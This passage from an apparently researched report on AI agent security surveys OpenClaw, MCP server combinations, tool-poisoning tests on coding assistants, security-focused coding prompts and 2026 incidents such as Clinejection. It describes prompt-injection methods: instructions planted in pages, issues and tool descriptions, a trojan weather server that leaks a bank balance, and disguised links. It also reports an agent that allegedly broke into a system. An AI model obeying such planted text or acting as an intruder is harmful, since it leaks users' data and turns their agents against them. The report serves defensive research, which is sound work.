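Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), published on 19 February, advised against running the agent on an ordinary personal or work computer. It recommended that companies wanting to try it use an isolated machine, accounts created only for the agent, and data that is not sensitive. They should also restrict the machine's outgoing connections and expect to rebuild it regularly. Microsoft recommended blocking high-risk sources of outside content unless there was a good reason to use them. But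 it assumed that the agent would eventually read something malicious, so it put more weight on limiting the damage than on prevention. These measures cover all three of the trifecta's conditions, though the term doesn't appear in the analysis. They also make the assistant less useful to someone like the car buyer, because it can't do much without its owner's real email.

Li and colleagues refer to a framing "sometimes described as" the lethal trifecta, and they widen its third condition to include acting on external services. Their sources for the passage include Microsoft's analysis, which gives good advice but doesn't contain the name or Willison's definition.

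Microsoft also warned about malicious "skills", a threat the trifecta doesn't describe well. Skills are packages of written instructions that users can add to OpenClaw, and they may include scripts. A malicious script can steal files without planted text having to influence the model. Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi Security first audited 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace and found 341 of them malicious, about 12 per cent. The known total later reached 1,184. Microsoft recommended treating a skill like any other outside code and requiring a person's explicit approval to install it.

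Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for digital industries, made a similar point about OpenClaw's limited built-in controls in a case study on trying it safely. It told users to be prepared to add guardrails themselves, which is a lot to expect of people who chose OpenClaw because it was easy to use.

### How MCP servers combine

OpenClaw puts the three capabilities into one program. MCP users can assemble them from separate servers without noticing. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how many servers could contribute. They collected 1,360 servers, with 12,230 tools, from two public directories and a popular list. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three people checked its work. The researchers then ran the suspicious tools in the programming assistant Cursor to see which really had the capability.

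| What the server's tools can do | Servers | Share of 1,360 |
|---|---|---|
| Take in outside content | 128 | 9.4% |
| Reach private data | 155 | 11.4% |
| Send data out | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one of these | 370 | 27.2% |
| All three | 2 | 0.1% |

The published overlaps between these groups don't quite add up, but the discrepancies are only one or two servers.

The counts are probably too low. The sample includes only servers that start with one of two standard commands, and about 30 per cent of those needed outside accounts that the researchers had difficulty getting. Such servers often give access to private data. Based on descriptions alone, 5,666 tools (46 per cent) looked risky, while tests confirmed 1,062 (8.7 per cent). The true share is probably between those figures. The count of two servers with all three capabilities also seems low, because researchers had already attacked servers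 from GitHub, Atlassian and Supabase that each provided all three.

Even on these cautious figures, checking servers one at a time would miss most of the danger. A single server picked at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of providing all three capabilities. With five random servers the chance is about 4 per cent, and with ten it is about 21 per cent. Real users don't choose at random. Someone setting up an office assistant is likely to want a web reader, a file reader and an email sender, which together provide all three capabilities.

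To see whether such combinations leak in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, nine of them from different servers, and planted an instruction on a page or in a message that the first tool would read. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded, even though the researchers had set Cursor to run tools without asking. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a planning board and a catalogue of music collections. Zhao's team thought the model didn't use these tools together because they had so little to do with one another.

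The results depended heavily on the model. The researchers tried one chain with three styles of planted text in five programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each resisted all 75 attempts, but the attack usually succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models date from 2025, and the researchers did not adapt the attacks to the ones that resisted. MCP lets a user connect the same servers to a strong or weak model, so a server's developer can't rely on the model to refuse.

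*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) shows on a smaller scale how ordinary such a combination can look. Croce and South added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server from MCP's own documentation. The server offered "budget-conscious" weather advice, such as whether to take a taxi in the rain, so it asked the agent for the user's bank balance. A legitimate banking server supplied the balance, and the weather server sent it to a public website. Claude's desktop app requested approval at every step, including the last. One of the researchers played the user and approved everything on purpose, so the test doesn't measure how many people would be fooled. Croce and South concede that a careful user might wonder why a weather service needs to send data anywhere, but the developers in Anthropic's study so rarely refused a dangerous command that it would be unwise to rely on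 users noticing.

### An old attack on new coding tools

Server developers and users can prevent only some attacks if the program that connects them accepts everything a server sends. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven such programs in November 2025 with four kinds of malicious tool description. The first nearly copied the adding tool that Invariant Labs had published seven months earlier, whose description asks for the user's secret files. The second told the assistant to run a logging tool before any other tool, so that the log would record everything the user did. The third hid an attacker's address behind an innocent-looking link, and the fourth asked the assistant to download and run a script.

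| Program | Secret files | Logging | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

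Cursor failed all four tests. It rejected a script from a domain with "attacker" in its name, but a real attacker would use a less obvious name. Invariant had demonstrated its original attack on Cursor, so Cursor's developers had more reason than most to know about tool poisoning. They had released many versions since then, but a nearly identical attack still worked on the one Huang's team tested.

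The 16 "safe" results are weak evidence that the programs themselves were secure. Five of the seven programs didn't check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly. Much of the protection came from the models. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, the three programs that refused to hand over secret files, were all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Huang and colleagues credit the model's own refusals. Cursor was using its default mixture of models, so the comparison can't show whether its different results came from poor program design or from models that are easier to trick. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test only because they run in a text terminal, which can't hide an address behind other words.

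All seven programs have changed since then, so the table doesn't show which one to use now. It is better evidence that by late 2025 most of their developers were relying on the model to handle the problem, even though the warning was public, specific and easy to reproduce.

The people who write MCP servers can make a hijacked agent less dangerous, and Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, list six mistakes that make it more so:

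- putting rules about where to send things into a tool's description, where an attacker can imitate them
- letting the agent fill in any recipient or address it likes
- passing one tool's output to another without checking where it will end up
- checking text for planted instructions but not images
- keeping no detailed log of risky actions
- trusting the agent to limit itself, with no checks on the server

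Hao and Tan chose these mistakes from known weaknesses and did not count how often real developers make them. They built sample servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency, and attacked them 2,579 times with four models. The attacks succeeded 31.9 per cent of the time overall and 38.7 per cent when the instruction was in an image. After the researchers hardened the servers, for example by restricting recipients to an approved list, their checker reported 16 problems instead of 27.

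Their checker could look for four of the six mistakes by reading a server's descriptions and settings. The researchers could detect the other two, unsafe forwarding and instructions in images, only by recording what a running agent did with the data. A developer who reviews a server's code before installing it, as Cursor's makers once advised, could therefore miss both even in a careful review.

### Old names in a new kind of prompt

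Security names can also reach software through coding tools, even when its developers have never thought about those names. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote descriptions of 100 small web applications and had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build every application twice. The first time, the prompt described only the application. The second time, it included an extra paragraph that told the tool to follow the OWASP Top 10 and listed particular flaws and fixes, such as parameterised queries against SQL injection and protection against cross-site scripting and request forgery.

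Standard scanners then examined all 400 applications. Those built without the paragraph had about 20 reported problems each, compared with between 13 and 14 for those built with it. After adjusting for the tool, the programming language and the complexity of the application, Andročec estimated the reduction at 35 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 29 to 40). The reduction was about the same for both tools. In the code the tools wrote themselves, serious findings fell from 103 to 54.

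As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside software packages in each application, and serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Warnings per package did not increase, so the total rose only because there were more packages. Many of the packages were unnecessary, because the tools treated the list of protections as a list of features to add. Among the applications that had no user accounts and allowed a comparison, 36 of the 38 built with the paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of their counterparts built without it.

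Nearly all of the extra warnings came from three packages that have close substitutes. The twelve applications that used only the substitutes had no serious package warnings. The 67 that used at least one of the three packages averaged about five. The comparison was not randomized and twelve is a small group, but the contrast suggests that a prompt should name the package as well as the protection.

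A scanner's finding is not a confirmed flaw, and much of the improvement was in simple matters such as missing security settings and overly detailed error messages. The experiment also can't show that the name "OWASP Top 10" caused the improvement, because the paragraph contained names and explicit fixes and was much longer than the plain prompt. Andročec suggests testing it against a harmless paragraph of the same length. The improvement may not hold for larger projects. Andročec cites a benchmark of feature requests for existing software, on which only 11.8 per cent of the best agent's solutions were secure and hints about the vulnerability did not help.

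Still, this is a new way for a list of threats to influence a product. A developer can paste in the paragraph without knowing what request forgery is, and the tool will probably add the one-time code. Web frameworks offer similar protection, but they give it automatically to everyone who uses them, while here someone has to remember to include the paragraph. Andročec asks why the tools don't build applications this way by default.

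The paragraph covers only old flaws with known fixes. Prompt injection has no fix comparable to the parameterised query, so nobody could add an equally dependable line about it. A developer could ask for an agent without one of the three dangerous capabilities, but Andročec did not test that kind of instruction.

### What developers know and what they do

These studies measured software, and none asked developers what they think "prompt injection" means. Willison's impressions and David C's conversations suggest that many get it wrong, but neither is based on a defined sample. A useful survey would describe several agents and ask which ones a stranger could turn against their users, since people can recite a definition without being able to apply it. The closest study in this research, by Perry and colleagues and cited by Andročec, found that participants wrote less secure code with an AI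 assistant and were more likely to believe it was secure. That finding concerns confidence in ordinary code, not knowledge of attacks on agents.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because people who understand the danger also accept it. In November 2025 someone told Google that its programming tool Antigravity could leak data through the address of an image, a route that researchers had been reporting in other products since 2023. Willison quotes the person who reported the problem as saying that Google knew about it and classified it as intended behaviour. Google's public list of known issues for Antigravity included data theft and the running of hostile code through prompt injection. Google was working on fixes but had released the product before they were ready.

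Even Willison, who coined both names, found the convenience of unrestricted agents hard to give up. In a talk in October 2025, he described getting enormous value from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible while worrying about the risks. In January 2026 he included himself among the many people who run such agents "practically as root", with almost unlimited power over the computer. Convenience may also explain the low use of read-only mode on GitHub's server, at about 17 per cent.

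*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an explanation that Johann Rehberger borrowed from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. An organisation that ignores a safety rule and gets away with it gradually comes to treat the unsafe practice as normal. Vaughan's best-known example is the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Each time an agent runs without restrictions and nothing bad happens, its owner has a little more reason to do it again, even though the danger hasn't changed. This explanation fits the OpenClaw users and Willison's account of himself, but is hard to test because someone who had correctly judged the risk to be small would behave the same way.

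### Willison's forecasts

Willison's forecast of a Challenger disaster for coding agents came from the same comparison. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) says the worst version would be a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It would take over a developer's agent through prompt injection, copy itself into the software packages that the developer publishes, and reach other developers through them.

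His record gives some reason for doubt. In summer 2025 he forecast a major breach, but it had not happened by January, when he conceded that he makes such a prediction every six months "and every six months it doesn't happen". A forecast that is repeatedly renewed will eventually come true if the event is possible at all, so one success would be little evidence that he can predict the timing. The failed forecasts are also only weak evidence that agents are safe, because attackers may have had easier ways to make money or thefts may have gone unnoticed.

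Clinejection is the 2026 incident that most resembles his worm. The makers of Cline, one of the programs in Huang's test, used an AI agent to sort issues filed on GitHub. In February, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in an issue's title could take over that agent and open a path to the credentials for publishing Cline. Days later, an attacker used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. OpenClaw is not malware, so the damage was slight, but the attacker could have chosen something worse. The attack reached real developers through a package they trusted. It fell well short of a Challenger disaster and did not spread from one victim to the next.

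Other events of the year resembled Willison's forecast that outsiders would turn people's own agents against them, but did not fulfil it. In July, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, but they were researchers (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). In September, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) described a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data, but there the agent was the intruder. An August report that criminals were developing tools for planting instructions where agents would read them comes closer to Willison's concern, though it shows intent and not yet a disaster (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

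In one confirmed case, Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agent's operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures. Developers who apply the trifecta usually look for untrusted content in strangers' emails, issues and web pages, and many would not have thought to check their own cloud provider's replies.
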